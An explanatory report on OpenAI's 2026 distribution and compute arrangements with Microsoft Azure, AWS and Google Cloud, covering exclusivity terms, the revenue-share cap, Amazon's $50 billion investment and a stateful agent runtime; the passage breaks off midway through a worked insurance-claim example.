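# OpenAI's position across Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud after October 2026

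## Selling models through a cloud and buying computing from one

On 21 October 2026, OpenAI and Google Cloud announced that Google's business customers would be able to buy OpenAI's most capable models and use them with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI already sold these models through Microsoft Azure and, since April 2026, through Amazon Web Services (AWS). With Google added, OpenAI sells to customers of all three major US cloud providers, as Fried noted in *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud* (2026).

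The same three companies also rent computers to OpenAI. People call both kinds of contract a "cloud deal", and both involve the same companies, so they are easy to confuse, but the money goes in opposite directions.

### One request, from the software to the bill

A cloud provider rents out computing, storage and software over the internet. An insurer, for example, might keep its records and run its programs on a provider's machines and pay a monthly bill. Over the years, it also sets up rules there for which employees and programs may see what. Moving all this is inconvenient, so a company might want its AI models in the same place. When OpenAI's models came to AWS, the head of AWS, Matt Garman, said customers had long wanted to run them where their applications and data already were, according to Fried.

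A model catalogue is a cloud provider's service for offering models from several makers. Microsoft's is Microsoft Foundry, Amazon's is Amazon Bedrock and Google's is Model Garden. In the autumn of 2026, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* listed new models in Model Garden from Anthropic, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek, which all compete with Google's own Gemini. Customers' software sends requests to most such models through an interface called an API. Google Cloud describes these partner models as "serverless", meaning that the customer has no machines to set up or maintain.

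Suppose the insurer has its claims files on Google Cloud and wants a model to summarise each new claim. Its claims program signs in with the Google Cloud credentials it already uses and sends a request to a Google web address. The request contains the text of the claim, an instruction, and the name of the model. Google Cloud's developer guide *OpenAI models* gives the name gpt-oss-120b-maas for one of the smaller OpenAI models that Google has hosted for some time.

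The catalogue checks that the program has permission to use the model and passes the request on. Providers add other controls around this step. For GPT-6 Astra on Foundry, Microsoft's list includes role-based access, private networking, content filtering and monitoring. The trained model then runs to answer the request. This step is called inference and is separate from the training that produced the model. The answer goes back to the insurer's program, which can request it in pieces so that a person watching the screen waits less.

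Sellers price model use by the token, a unit of text that is roughly a short word or part of one, and they usually charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads:

cost of a request = (tokens read × price per token read) + (tokens written × price per token written)

At hypothetical prices of $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, an insurer using an OpenAI model through Google Cloud would pay 0.6 cents for the model to read a 3,000-token claim and 0.3 cents for it to write a 300-token summary. Processing 100,000 claims a month would cost $900. The charge would appear on the insurer's Google Cloud invoice with storage and other services, so the insurer wouldn't need an account with OpenAI.

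Codex works slightly differently because the agent can run on the developer's own computer, where it reads and edits code, and send only its model requests to the cloud. Developers connect the Codex command-line tool or desktop app to Google's platform, and Google Cloud processes the requests, as Pogorelec explained in *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (2026). AWS customers can set Codex to use GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

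The company that bills a customer for a model may not be the one that runs it. On 22 October 2026, a day after the OpenAI announcement, Anthropic launched a second way of using its Claude models through Google Cloud, in which customers pay Google but Anthropic runs the service and processes the data. Google has said that OpenAI's models run on dedicated Google Cloud infrastructure, but neither Google nor OpenAI has said who operates the serving system from day to day, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA* (2026). A bank with strict rules on which outside firms may handle its data would want to know who the operator is.

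### Seller and supplier

Google sells the insurer access to GPT-6 Astra under a distribution agreement, a contract that lets a cloud provider sell OpenAI's models or products to its own customers. The customer pays the provider, which passes the money on to OpenAI, usually after taking a cut, as Hu noted in *OpenAI to sell its top models on Google Cloud* (2026).

A compute agreement is a contract under which OpenAI pays a cloud provider for computing capacity to train and run its models. The provider is OpenAI's supplier in this case, whereas under a distribution agreement it sells OpenAI's models.

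Selling models through a cloud provider and buying computing from one create different kinds of dependence. If a provider stops selling OpenAI's models, OpenAI loses some revenue, but at least some of those customers will find the models elsewhere, including from OpenAI itself. OpenAI may be unable to serve its existing customers, regardless of which company sold them the models, if a provider withdraws a large block of computing capacity.

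Google's case shows that a cloud provider can supply OpenAI with computing without selling its models. OpenAI and Google finalised a compute agreement in May 2025 after months of discussion, and by July OpenAI's website listed Google Cloud among its suppliers, together with Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave (Cyprus Mail, 2025). The announcement that Google would also sell OpenAI's frontier models came seventeen months after the compute agreement. Until then, a Google Cloud customer using ChatGPT might have received answers from a Google data centre, but had to buy access to the underlying model from another company to build it into its own software.

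Oracle followed the same order. It was a supplier by July 2025, and only in June 2026 did OpenAI (2026) announce that Oracle's cloud customers would soon be able to spend their Oracle credits on OpenAI's models and Codex. (So the three major providers are not OpenAI's only cloud sellers, although they are the ones that matter most here.)

Selling models and buying computing overlap in one respect, because selling a model through a catalogue also takes computers. If Google's customers send a million requests to GPT-6 Astra, Google's machines have to process them. Presumably the price per token covers that cost. But OpenAI cannot train its next model or run ChatGPT on capacity that Google sets aside for its own customers' requests, so it still needs a compute agreement for those purposes.

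The companies' statements don't always distinguish selling models through a cloud from buying computing from one. The October announcement, which Newsroom America carried as *OpenAI Brings Frontier Models and Codex to Google Cloud's Model Garden* (2026), ends with "Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner." That could refer to Microsoft as a seller of OpenAI's models, a supplier of its computing, or both.

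### Committed spend and marketplace purchases

Large customers often agree to a committed spend instead of paying a cloud provider's list price month by month. This is an amount they contract to spend with the provider over a set period, often in return for a discount. Suppose the insurer has committed to spend $30 million with Google over three years. After two and a half years, it has spent $22 million and expects to use only $4 million more. That would leave it $4 million short of its commitment, and under a typical contract it would still owe Google the shortfall.

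Suppose the company now wants $1 million worth of an OpenAI model. If it buys from OpenAI directly, it spends an additional $1 million and needs a new contract and probably a new security review. If it buys through Google and the purchase counts towards its commitment, it uses money it would have owed Google anyway, so the model is in effect free. A company that was going to use up its commitment anyway gains much less, mainly a simpler purchase and perhaps a better negotiating position at the next renewal.

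In the October announcement, OpenAI and Google Cloud said that customers would be able to draw down their commitments in this way. OpenAI had already made purchasing a large part of its pitch elsewhere. At the AWS launch in April, it stressed that customers could use their existing AWS security, governance and procurement arrangements. The Oracle offer in June promised access to OpenAI's models "without creating a new purchasing path."

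Google Cloud customers buy OpenAI's models through Google Cloud Marketplace, an online shop for other companies' products, and the charge appears on their Google invoice. The models also qualify for Google's Flexible Savings Plans, under which, as Pogorelec described them, a customer commits to a certain monthly spending and gets lower token prices across several model makers. The customer can apply that commitment to Gemini one month and to an OpenAI model the next, so the plans bring Google revenue without tying the customer to any one maker.

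### Private preview and general availability

A cloud provider can announce a product well before most customers can use it. Google Cloud defines a preview as a stage at which customers can test a product that may still lack features. Google makes no commitment to provide technical support for previews and offers no service-level agreement, a contractual promise about, for example, the minimum share of time a service will work. Unless Google states otherwise, it intends previews for test environments only.

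General availability (GA) means release for production use to all eligible customers, with a service-level agreement where one applies. Production use means use in real operations, such as handling live claims from paying policyholders.

Google launched OpenAI's frontier models in private preview, which is open to fewer customers than an ordinary preview. Participants need an invitation and may use the models for development and internal testing but not for production, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud's Model Garden in Limited Preview* (2026). An invited insurer, for example, could test GPT-6 Astra on old claims but could not yet use it on new ones.

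Google Cloud says its previews last about six months on average, but Grok 4.7, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, went from preview on 30 September 2026 to general availability on 27 October, less than four weeks later. OpenAI's announcement promised general availability "in the coming weeks." Google Cloud's release notes through 23 November don't record general availability for OpenAI's GPT-6 models. They do record it for Grok 4.7 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so the GPT-6 models most likely hadn't reached it by then. On AWS, GPT-6 Astra had been generally available since 8 September.

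### The OpenAI models that anyone may host

Cloud providers can offer OpenAI's gpt-oss models without a distribution agreement. These models are "open-weight", meaning that OpenAI has published their weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the weights and run the models, and the Apache 2.0 licence permits commercial use.

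The models come in two sizes. The larger has 120 billion weights and runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Google Cloud describes it as nearly equal on core reasoning tests to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models in the spring of 2025. The smaller has 20 billion weights and can run on a device with 16 gigabytes of memory. Both are useful, but they are far behind GPT-6 Astra.

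Google Cloud has offered both gpt-oss models since 2025, either as a managed service or as software that customers deploy themselves. A version of its documentation last updated on 4 September 2025 is titled "OpenAI models" and includes a note that they are not a Google product. So OpenAI models were available on Google Cloud more than a year before the October announcement, but not the frontier models that most business customers mean when they ask for OpenAI. AWS made the same distinction in April 2026, when it told customers that they could get OpenAI's frontier models on Bedrock "for the first time". From here on, "OpenAI's models" means the frontier models unless gpt-oss is named.

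### Timeline

- October 2025: OpenAI and Microsoft sign a revised agreement that keeps Azure as the required route to most of OpenAI's services for developers.
- February 2026: Amazon invests $15 billion in OpenAI and announces plans for another $35 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).
- 27 April 2026: OpenAI and Microsoft announce a further revision, which lifts that requirement, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026).
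- 28 April 2026: AWS opens a limited preview of OpenAI's frontier models and Codex, which it announced in *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)* (2026).
- 21 October 2026: OpenAI and Google Cloud announce that OpenAI's frontier models and Codex are coming to Model Garden, and Google opens its private preview.

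## Exclusivity and what Microsoft kept when it ended

Microsoft had several exclusive rights and lost them at different times, so news reports that disagree about when its exclusivity ended are each partly right. Fortune (2025) reported that the agreement OpenAI and Microsoft revised in October 2025 ended Microsoft's "exclusive cloud rights". That revision ended Microsoft's first claim on OpenAI's purchases of computing, but Microsoft was still the only cloud provider that could sell access to OpenAI's models through an API until 27 April 2026. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) dates the end of exclusivity to when the companies revised the agreement again, six months after the October revision.

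### Four rights under one word

Microsoft's best-known exclusive right made it the only cloud provider that could sell OpenAI's frontier models, though OpenAI could still sell them itself. In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) described OpenAI's API as exclusive to Azure but available both through Microsoft's own service and directly from OpenAI. Requests ran on Azure either way, so customers who bought access from OpenAI were still using Microsoft's computers. According to The Information, a technology news site, businesses bought more access to the models directly from OpenAI than from Microsoft over three years.

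The licence covers use of the technology itself. It lets Microsoft build OpenAI's models into its own products, such as Copilot, and while it was exclusive, OpenAI could not give another company the same rights. Selling and licensing overlap when a cloud provider runs a model on its own machines, because the provider presumably needs permission to hold and use the weights. Amazon may therefore have needed the restrictions on both selling and licensing to end before it could offer the frontier models in Bedrock.

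Microsoft's right of first refusal covered OpenAI's purchases of computing capacity, not its dealings with customers. If Oracle offered OpenAI capacity, for example, OpenAI could accept only if Microsoft declined to supply it instead. Until January 2025, Microsoft had the exclusive right to supply new capacity. It then exchanged that right for first refusal and also approved OpenAI's building of additional capacity, mainly for research and training. OpenAI finalised its compute agreement with Google four months later, so Microsoft presumably declined to supply that capacity.

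First release means that a cloud provider gets a new product before any other provider does. A term granting this would have added little while no other provider could sell the API, and the companies' announcements of January and October 2025 do not include one.

Microsoft's exclusive rights to sell and to use the technology were both due to end if OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely, AI that matches people at most kinds of work.

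| Right | Before October 2025 | After the October 2025 agreement | After 27 April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sole right among cloud providers to sell OpenAI's models | Microsoft | Microsoft, for API products, until AGI | Nobody |
| Sole licence to the technology | Microsoft | Microsoft, until AGI | Nobody (Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence) |
| First refusal on OpenAI's computing | Microsoft, from January 2025 | Nobody | Nobody |
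| First release | No announced term | No announced term | Microsoft, with an exception |

Microsoft thus gave up two of the four rights in April 2026 and gained one.

### The October 2025 agreement

In the October agreement, Microsoft supported OpenAI's plan to turn its business arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. After the restructuring, Microsoft held roughly 27% of the company, a stake that OpenAI (2025) valued at about $135 billion.

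The agreement also reduced a risk that Microsoft had carried for years. Under the earlier contract, OpenAI's board alone could declare that the company had reached AGI. Microsoft could then keep using the models it already had but might lose access to later ones, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. From October 2025, an independent panel of experts had to verify any such declaration, and Microsoft's licence to models and products ran through 2032 whether or not OpenAI reached AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods used to develop the models, would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI.

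The revenue share, the percentage of revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft, would also end once the panel verified AGI, although OpenAI would make the payments over a longer period than before.

OpenAI could now develop products jointly with other companies and serve them on any cloud, except for API products, which remained exclusive to Azure. However, OpenAI could give US national security customers API access on any cloud. The announcement doesn't define an API product, and the definition became very important four months later.

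### The stateful runtime

In February 2026, OpenAI promised Amazon a stateful runtime, software in which AI agents run and keep track of their work. It was unclear whether this runtime counted as an API product.

Stateless and stateful software differ in what the server stores between requests. When the insurer's program requests a summary of a claim, it sends the claim's full text, and the server can delete everything once it has answered. This is a stateless call. Suppose the insurer instead wants an agent to handle a claim from start to finish. On Monday the agent reads the claim and asks the policyholder for a repair estimate. The estimate arrives on Thursday, and on Friday the agent checks it against the policy and proposes a payment. Something has to store what the agent has read, which tools it may use and what it is waiting for. A stateful runtime stores this on the server, so the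 insurer's own software doesn't have to keep the history and resend it at every step.

OpenAI could argue that the October agreement allowed such a runtime on any cloud, because from the outside it looks like a finished product rather than an API to a model. But the language model inside an agent is normally stateless, so at each step the runtime collects the relevant history, sends it to the model as one long input and stores the reply. Handling a single claim might take fifty of these calls, each much like the calls that only Azure had the right to host. If they counted as API calls, the runtime could run in Amazon's data centres, but the model would still have to run in Microsoft's.

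On the day of the Amazon deal, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement on Microsoft's blog that Azure remained the exclusive cloud provider of "stateless" OpenAI APIs. They added that any stateless calls to OpenAI's models resulting from work with another company, including Amazon, would run on Azure. They also said that the October terms had not changed, although in October they had written of "Azure API exclusivity" without the word "stateless", which they did not define in the new statement.

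Both companies could cite the statement. OpenAI could argue that exclusivity over stateless APIs did not cover a stateful runtime. Microsoft could answer that every model call the runtime made was a stateless call resulting from work with Amazon. Microsoft's argument seems stronger on the technical facts, but it would have left Amazon with little more than the storage and bookkeeping around a model that ran elsewhere, and it's hard to believe Amazon thought it was buying only that.

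The companies were clearer about Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing teams of AI agents. They said it would keep running on Azure, even though Amazon had become its exclusive third-party cloud distributor.

Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal but took no legal action (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*). The April amendment then allowed OpenAI to serve all its products through any cloud provider, so the companies no longer had to settle whether the runtime was an API product. They didn't say whose reading had been correct. The day after the amendment, AWS opened a preview that included ordinary access to OpenAI's models, which the October terms would not have allowed under any reading.

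### The April 2026 terms

OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft announced the amendment in identical words. Its terms are:

- Microsoft remains OpenAI's "primary cloud partner", which on its own gives it no right that an outsider could check.
- OpenAI's products ship first on Azure, with an exception for capabilities that Microsoft doesn't support. This is the first-ship term.
- OpenAI can serve all its products to customers through any cloud provider.
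- Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention the separate rights to research.
- Microsoft no longer pays a revenue share to OpenAI. Payments had previously gone in both directions.
- OpenAI keeps paying its revenue share to Microsoft through 2030, at the same percentage as before but up to a total cap, and regardless of how its technology progresses.

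Microsoft's licence lasts until 2032, but its exclusivity ended immediately. Even specialists have confused the two. For example, *An Eye on OpenAI* (Rolfes, 2026), a research note for the data company PitchBook, states that the exclusive licence ends after 2032.

The announcement gives neither the percentage nor the cap. Microsoft's share is usually given as 20%, a figure that The Information has reported from the original agreement and Ars Technica stated as fact. *OpenAI's trillion-dollar question* (Mawson, 2026) gives the same figure. The rate is probably right, given how long it has circulated.

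There is less evidence for the size of the cap. In May 2026, The Information reported that it was $38 billion, citing one person with knowledge of the arrangement. Reuters could not immediately verify the figure (Palyekar, *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports*). Rolfes and others have since treated the figure as settled, but their use of it is not further evidence.

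### "Cannot and chooses not to"

The exception to the first-ship term applies if Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". The wording is odd, because a company that cannot do something doesn't usually have to choose not to. Foley paraphrased it as "unable or unwilling", and w.media's *Microsoft and OpenAI revise partnership terms on cloud access* (2026) also replaces "and" with "or", which makes the exception much wider.

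Suppose OpenAI has a new agent product that needs a kind of storage that Azure may or may not offer. Whether OpenAI could release it elsewhere first would depend on the word:

| Microsoft's position | With "and" | With "or" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can support it and wants to | Azure first | Azure first |
| Can support it but doesn't want to | Azure first | Exception applies |
| Cannot yet support it but wants to | Azure first | Exception applies |
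| Cannot support it and doesn't want to | Exception applies | Exception applies |

Taken literally, the "and" in the second row means that if Microsoft refused a product it was able to host, OpenAI still could not release it first on another cloud. Neither company is likely to have wanted that. A more sensible reading is that Microsoft lacks the capability today and decides not to build it. This still leaves Microsoft with a good deal of control, since it could prevent OpenAI from releasing the product first elsewhere by saying that it intends to build what is missing. It is unclear how long OpenAI would then have to wait.

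The contract may well be clearer than the announcement. Both companies published the phrase, so it can't be one press office's mistake, but it could be a clumsy compromise between their lawyers.

The rest of the term is also vague. The companies don't say how far ahead "first" has to be, so a lead of an hour might satisfy it. Nor do they say whether a product "ships" when a preview opens or only at general availability. If a preview is enough, Microsoft could have its first release months before most Azure customers could use the product for real work. The announcement also doesn't make clear whether Azure has to come before OpenAI's own app or only before other cloud providers. This matters because a company will usually want to put a new model in its own app on the first day.

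### The revenue share and its cap

On the reported figures, OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue until the payments add up to $38 billion. The cap is reached when

revenue counted = $38 billion ÷ 0.20 = $190 billion

Until OpenAI reaches the cap, it owes Microsoft $200,000 on a $1 million sale. After that, it owes Microsoft nothing and keeps the $1 million, less any cut the cloud provider takes.

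OpenAI would probably reach the cap in 2028 if it met its ambitious revenue targets, according to GMT8 Press' *OpenAI reaches latest agreement with Microsoft, by 2030 can save $97 billion* (2026), which summarises The Information's report. Rolfes also gives 2028, but some of the revenue figures in his note imply a later date. He gives OpenAI's revenue target for 2026 as about $30 billion and projects about $62 billion for 2028. Even if revenue reached $62 billion in 2027, it would total $154 billion from 2026 to 2028, and OpenAI would pay a fifth of that, or $31 billion. Including 2025, when revenue was about $13 billion, would raise the payments to only $33 billion. On these figures, OpenAI would reach the cap in 2029.

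The saving depends just as much on how fast OpenAI's revenue grows. The Information calculated that OpenAI might have paid as much as $135 billion through 2030 without the cap, which is how it reached its headline figure of $97 billion saved. At a 20% share of revenue, OpenAI would have to earn $675 billion to owe $135 billion. Rolfes's estimate of uncapped payments is lower, at $108 billion.

| Revenue counted through 2030 | Owed at 20% without a cap | Owed with the cap | Saving | Average rate paid |
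| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $190 billion | $38 billion | $38 billion | $0 | 20% |
| $300 billion | $60 billion | $38 billion | $22 billion | 12.7% |
| $540 billion | $108 billion | $38 billion | $70 billion | 7.0% |
| $675 billion | $135 billion | $38 billion | $97 billion | 5.6% |

If OpenAI grows much more slowly than it hopes, then, the cap is worth little or nothing to it.

Before the April amendment, OpenAI had told some shareholders that it expected the share of revenue going to commercial partners, mainly Microsoft, to fall from just under 20% to about 8% by the end of the decade, The Information reported. That would have left it with more than $50 billion in extra revenue. A falling rate would have helped OpenAI sooner than a cap, under which it pays the full 20% during the years in which it is losing the most money.

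Rolfes nevertheless estimates that, because of the cap, the revenue share came to only about 5% of OpenAI's revenue in the first quarter of 2026. This estimate is hard to reconcile with the announced terms, because the quarter ended almost four weeks before the amendment and the companies said the percentage would stay the same. A 20% share of that quarter's $5.7 billion would be about $1.1 billion. The 5% may be an average over the whole period, like the 5.6% in the table.

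It isn't public whether the $38 billion cap counts only payments made after 27 April 2026 or earlier ones too. At a 20% rate, counting all of 2025 would use about $2.6 billion of the cap, so OpenAI would reach it after another $177 billion of revenue instead of $190 billion. The payments would then end a few months earlier at most.

In their February statement, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the revenue share "has always included" revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers. The April announcement keeps the percentage and doesn't mention any change in what it applies to. Sales through AWS and Google therefore probably count towards both what OpenAI owes and the cap, but neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has confirmed this since the amendment.

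They also haven't said which amount the percentage applies to. Suppose a customer pays AWS $100 for OpenAI's models and AWS keeps a hypothetical $20. Microsoft's 20% share would be $20 if it applies to the customer's payment and $16 if it applies to the $80 OpenAI receives.

Microsoft's accounts don't settle these questions. Its annual report records $24.1 billion of revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, but doesn't separate revenue-share payments from OpenAI's purchases of computing. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reported that OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the following quarter, about 11% of the total. Most of this must be for computing. If OpenAI earned $30 billion a year, a 20% share would come to only $1.5 billion a quarter.

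### Why both companies agreed

OpenAI had two fairly clear reasons. It wanted to sell to companies that kept their data and software on other clouds. In a leaked memo, it called demand since the Amazon deal "frankly staggering", according to Windows Central, though a company's account of its own demand deserves some caution. It also had to consider the $35 billion that Amazon planned to invest but had not yet paid in, because a long dispute over the runtime could have put the partnership behind that money at risk.

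OpenAI was also preparing to go public, and in June 2026 it filed confidentially for a listing. A capped total is easier to explain to investors than a fifth of all revenue for years to come. Rolfes argued that OpenAI's plan to make a profit by 2030 doesn't work without the cap.

In return, OpenAI gave up the chance to stop the payments early. Under the October terms, the payments would have ended if the panel had verified AGI in, say, 2028. Now they continue through 2030 unless OpenAI reaches the cap first.

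Microsoft's reasons are less clear, because it gave up a right that The Information says it "fought hard to preserve". The right may have become less valuable. Customers were already buying more from OpenAI directly than from Microsoft, and Microsoft had begun working with Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, to offer its customers a wider choice. David Berry, an analyst at the research firm Directions on Microsoft, told Foley that Microsoft was reducing its exposure to OpenAI. His colleague Wes Miller thought the change would also help distract regulators who worried that Microsoft was locking customers in.

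In return for giving up exclusivity, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share, and a finding of AGI could no longer end OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. Microsoft also stood to benefit as a supplier, because OpenAI had contracted in October to buy another $250 billion of Azure services and could more easily pay for them if it sold its products more widely.

By June 2026 Microsoft also owned about 25% of OpenAI, counting all securities that can be converted into shares. Its stake had fallen from 27% in October 2025 because OpenAI had raised money from other investors. Microsoft had put in $11.9 billion of a promised $13 billion. Its planning documents from early 2023 set a target of a $92 billion return, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026), and on paper the stake was worth more than that by October 2025. At the $852 billion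 valuation that Rolfes uses, a quarter of OpenAI is worth $213 billion, so Microsoft has a lot to gain if OpenAI grows, even if that growth comes through Microsoft's competitors.

The cap can still cost Microsoft money despite its stake in OpenAI. If OpenAI saved $97 billion and its value rose by the same amount, Microsoft's quarter share of that gain would be about $24 billion, leaving it $73 billion worse off before tax. But Microsoft would have received the full $135 billion only if OpenAI had met its highest revenue targets, perhaps without access to customers on AWS and Google Cloud, and the panel had found no AGI before 2030. Microsoft accepted a smaller claim that it is more likely to collect. When an insurer buys an OpenAI model through AWS today, Microsoft misses out on the sale, but it probably still receives a fifth of OpenAI's revenue from it, and it owns about a quarter of OpenAI.

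## The Amazon agreement: investment, sales rights and agents

OpenAI and Amazon signed their agreement on 27 February 2026, two months before Microsoft gave up its exclusivity. OpenAI (2026) announced five parts: Amazon would invest $50 billion, AWS would distribute Frontier, the two companies would build a stateful runtime for agents, they would develop custom models for Amazon's own products, and OpenAI would buy more computing from AWS. Amazon has since paid the full $50 billion, apparently earlier than required. The agent product was still in preview at the start of December.

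### Investor, seller and supplier at once

Amazon owns shares in OpenAI, sells OpenAI's products and rents it computers. This is a tied deal, meaning the partners signed several contracts together and made at least one depend on another. A dispute over sales can therefore also put an investment at risk.

| Amazon's role | Contract | What Amazon provides | What Amazon gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
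| Investor | Equity commitment letter and share purchase | $50 billion | About 5% of OpenAI |
| Seller | Joint collaboration agreement | Access to its cloud customers | OpenAI's products to sell (any cut is undisclosed) |
| Supplier | Cloud services contract | Computing | OpenAI's payments |

The collaboration agreement and the cloud contract are secret. Amazon filed its letter, *Equity Commitment* (2026), with the US financial regulator but blacked out many of the terms.

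Under the letter, if the collaboration agreement ended, Amazon would not have to invest any amount it had not yet paid. If the agreement had ended at the end of June 2026, when $21.3 billion was outstanding, Amazon would have kept the shares it had already bought and owed nothing more, and OpenAI would have had to find that money elsewhere. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, pointed out that outsiders can't tell how either company could end the collaboration agreement.

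Some of Amazon's investment also returns to Amazon as AWS revenue. In an example from Fortune (2025), based on the $10 billion figure reported that December, Amazon pays OpenAI $10 billion, OpenAI spends it on AWS computing, and AWS reports $10 billion of new revenue. OpenAI gives Amazon shares in return, so the computing isn't quite free, although Fortune described it that way. In February OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its planned purchases from AWS. Amazon's $50 billion could cover at most half of that addition, and OpenAI needs customers or other investors to pay for the rest.

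### The conditions on the $35 billion

Amazon agreed to invest $15 billion in OpenAI at the end of March 2026 and $35 billion later. The share numbers in the letter imply the same price for both investments, about $687.69 a share, so Amazon would gain if OpenAI's value rose before the later payment and lose if it fell.

Amazon could buy the remaining shares whenever it liked. Either of two events would have obliged it to buy all of them:

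- OpenAI lists its shares in the United States. Amazon would have to pay four weeks after OpenAI gave notice of the listing, or five business days after OpenAI filed its registration papers publicly, whichever came later.
- A "Mandatory Funding Event" occurs. Amazon would have to pay five business days after hearing of it, but it blacked out the definition.

The Information reported in February that the conditions might include a stock market listing or AGI. GeekWire doubted that AGI was one of them, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." But his remark doesn't rule out a clause that makes Amazon pay when AGI is reached, because such a clause would not end the deal.

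Even then, Amazon had to pay only if further conditions held. For example, the necessary regulators had to have approved the purchase, and OpenAI could not be insolvent or have agreed to sell itself. Amazon blacked out two conditions under the heading "Commercial Agreements", which presumably concerned OpenAI's conduct under the sales and computing contracts. It also blacked out the definition of a "Specified Event", but other clauses partly describe it. OpenAI had to report such an event within two business days of its senior managers learning of it, and Amazon could postpone its payment until the event ended. A legal claim by Microsoft would fit this description, as would many other events.

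Amazon paid the $35 billion without waiting for either event. It invested $15 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $13.7 billion in the second, and the remaining $21.3 billion between 30 June and its quarterly filing of 31 July, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. Descriptions of the $35 billion as conditional are therefore out of date.

Amazon gave no reason for paying. According to 张's summary on a Chinese financial news site, *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, the Financial Times reported that neither event had happened and that Amazon agreed to pay in full only after OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their contract in April. The instalments support this account, because a listing or a Mandatory Funding Event would normally have obliged Amazon to buy all the remaining shares at once, whereas a voluntary buyer could split the purchase. The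 evidence isn't conclusive, since the letter also allowed a partial purchase if the law did not yet permit the whole. OpenAI's confidential filing in June for a listing would not have been enough to force the payment, but it made a listing more likely. If Amazon expected to have to pay the same price within months, paying early cost it little.

The Financial Times put Amazon's stake at about 5%, a figure on which Amazon declined to comment. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, $50 billion would buy 5.9%, so the reported figure is probably rounded or based on a wider count of shares. According to 钛媒体's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*, Amazon's preferred shares will convert into ordinary shares if OpenAI lists, and Amazon expects a lock-up, a period after the listing when it cannot sell.

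If the partnership ended now, OpenAI would keep the $50 billion and Amazon would keep its OpenAI shares. The public text of the letter has no clause allowing Amazon to ask for its money back. OpenAI could still lose sales through AWS, and perhaps computing capacity, but the risk of losing the unpaid part of the investment lasted only about five months.

### Who else may sell Frontier

On Frontier, the insurer might have one agent for claims, one for suspected fraud and one for letters to policyholders, all using the same records and following the same rules.

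AWS is Frontier's "exclusive third-party cloud distribution provider", so no other cloud provider can sell it. OpenAI can still sell Frontier itself because it is not a third party. The exclusive right covers distribution but not hosting, so Frontier can run on another provider's machines.

| How the insurer might get Frontier | Does the phrase allow it? |
| --- | --- |
| Directly from OpenAI | Yes |
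| Directly from OpenAI, running on Azure | Yes, because Microsoft hosts it but doesn't sell it |
| Through AWS | Yes |
| Through Microsoft's cloud | No |
| Through Google Cloud | No |

An insurer that keeps everything on Google Cloud can therefore use Frontier, but can't buy it through Google or count the price towards its committed spend there. Once OpenAI's models leave private preview on Google Cloud, the insurer can buy them through Google and build its own agents with them, because the exclusive right covers only Frontier.

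It is less clear where Frontier runs when a customer buys it through AWS. GeekWire understood the February terms to mean that it would stay on Microsoft's machines whoever sold it. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* gives a different account, in which customers who buy through Amazon get it from Bedrock and those who buy from OpenAI get it from Azure. (The article discloses that the AI educator Andrew Ng, whose company publishes it, sits on Amazon's board.)

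Some evidence supports each account. Microsoft and OpenAI said in February that Frontier would stay on Azure, but OpenAI also said the computing it was buying from AWS would support demand for Frontier. Since the April amendment, OpenAI has been free to run Frontier in Amazon's data centres.

The amendment probably left Amazon's exclusive right intact. It released OpenAI from a promise to Microsoft, but Amazon's right comes from a separate contract, and neither OpenAI nor Amazon has announced any change to it. The October deal with Google is consistent with this, because it covers models and Codex but not Frontier. The first-ship term does not necessarily conflict with Amazon's right either, because if OpenAI sells Frontier itself and runs it on Azure, the product can ship there first without Microsoft selling it.

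Amazon may not have made much use of the right so far. Its dated log of OpenAI products added to Bedrock doesn't include Frontier in the entries from April to September (Amazon, 2026).

### What the runtime keeps between steps

OpenAI's agents need more than a record of the conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing the Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) lists what the runtime carries from one step to the next: memory and history, the state of tools and workflows, the agent's use of its working environment, and its identity and permissions. For the insurer's claim, this might work as follows:

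1. On Monday, the insurer starts an agent on a claim for water damage. The runtime gives the agent an identity, much like an employee's login, with its own permissions. This agent may read claims and write to policyholders, but it may not approve payments above $1,000.
2. The agent reads the claim and the policy. The runtime stores what it read and what it concluded.
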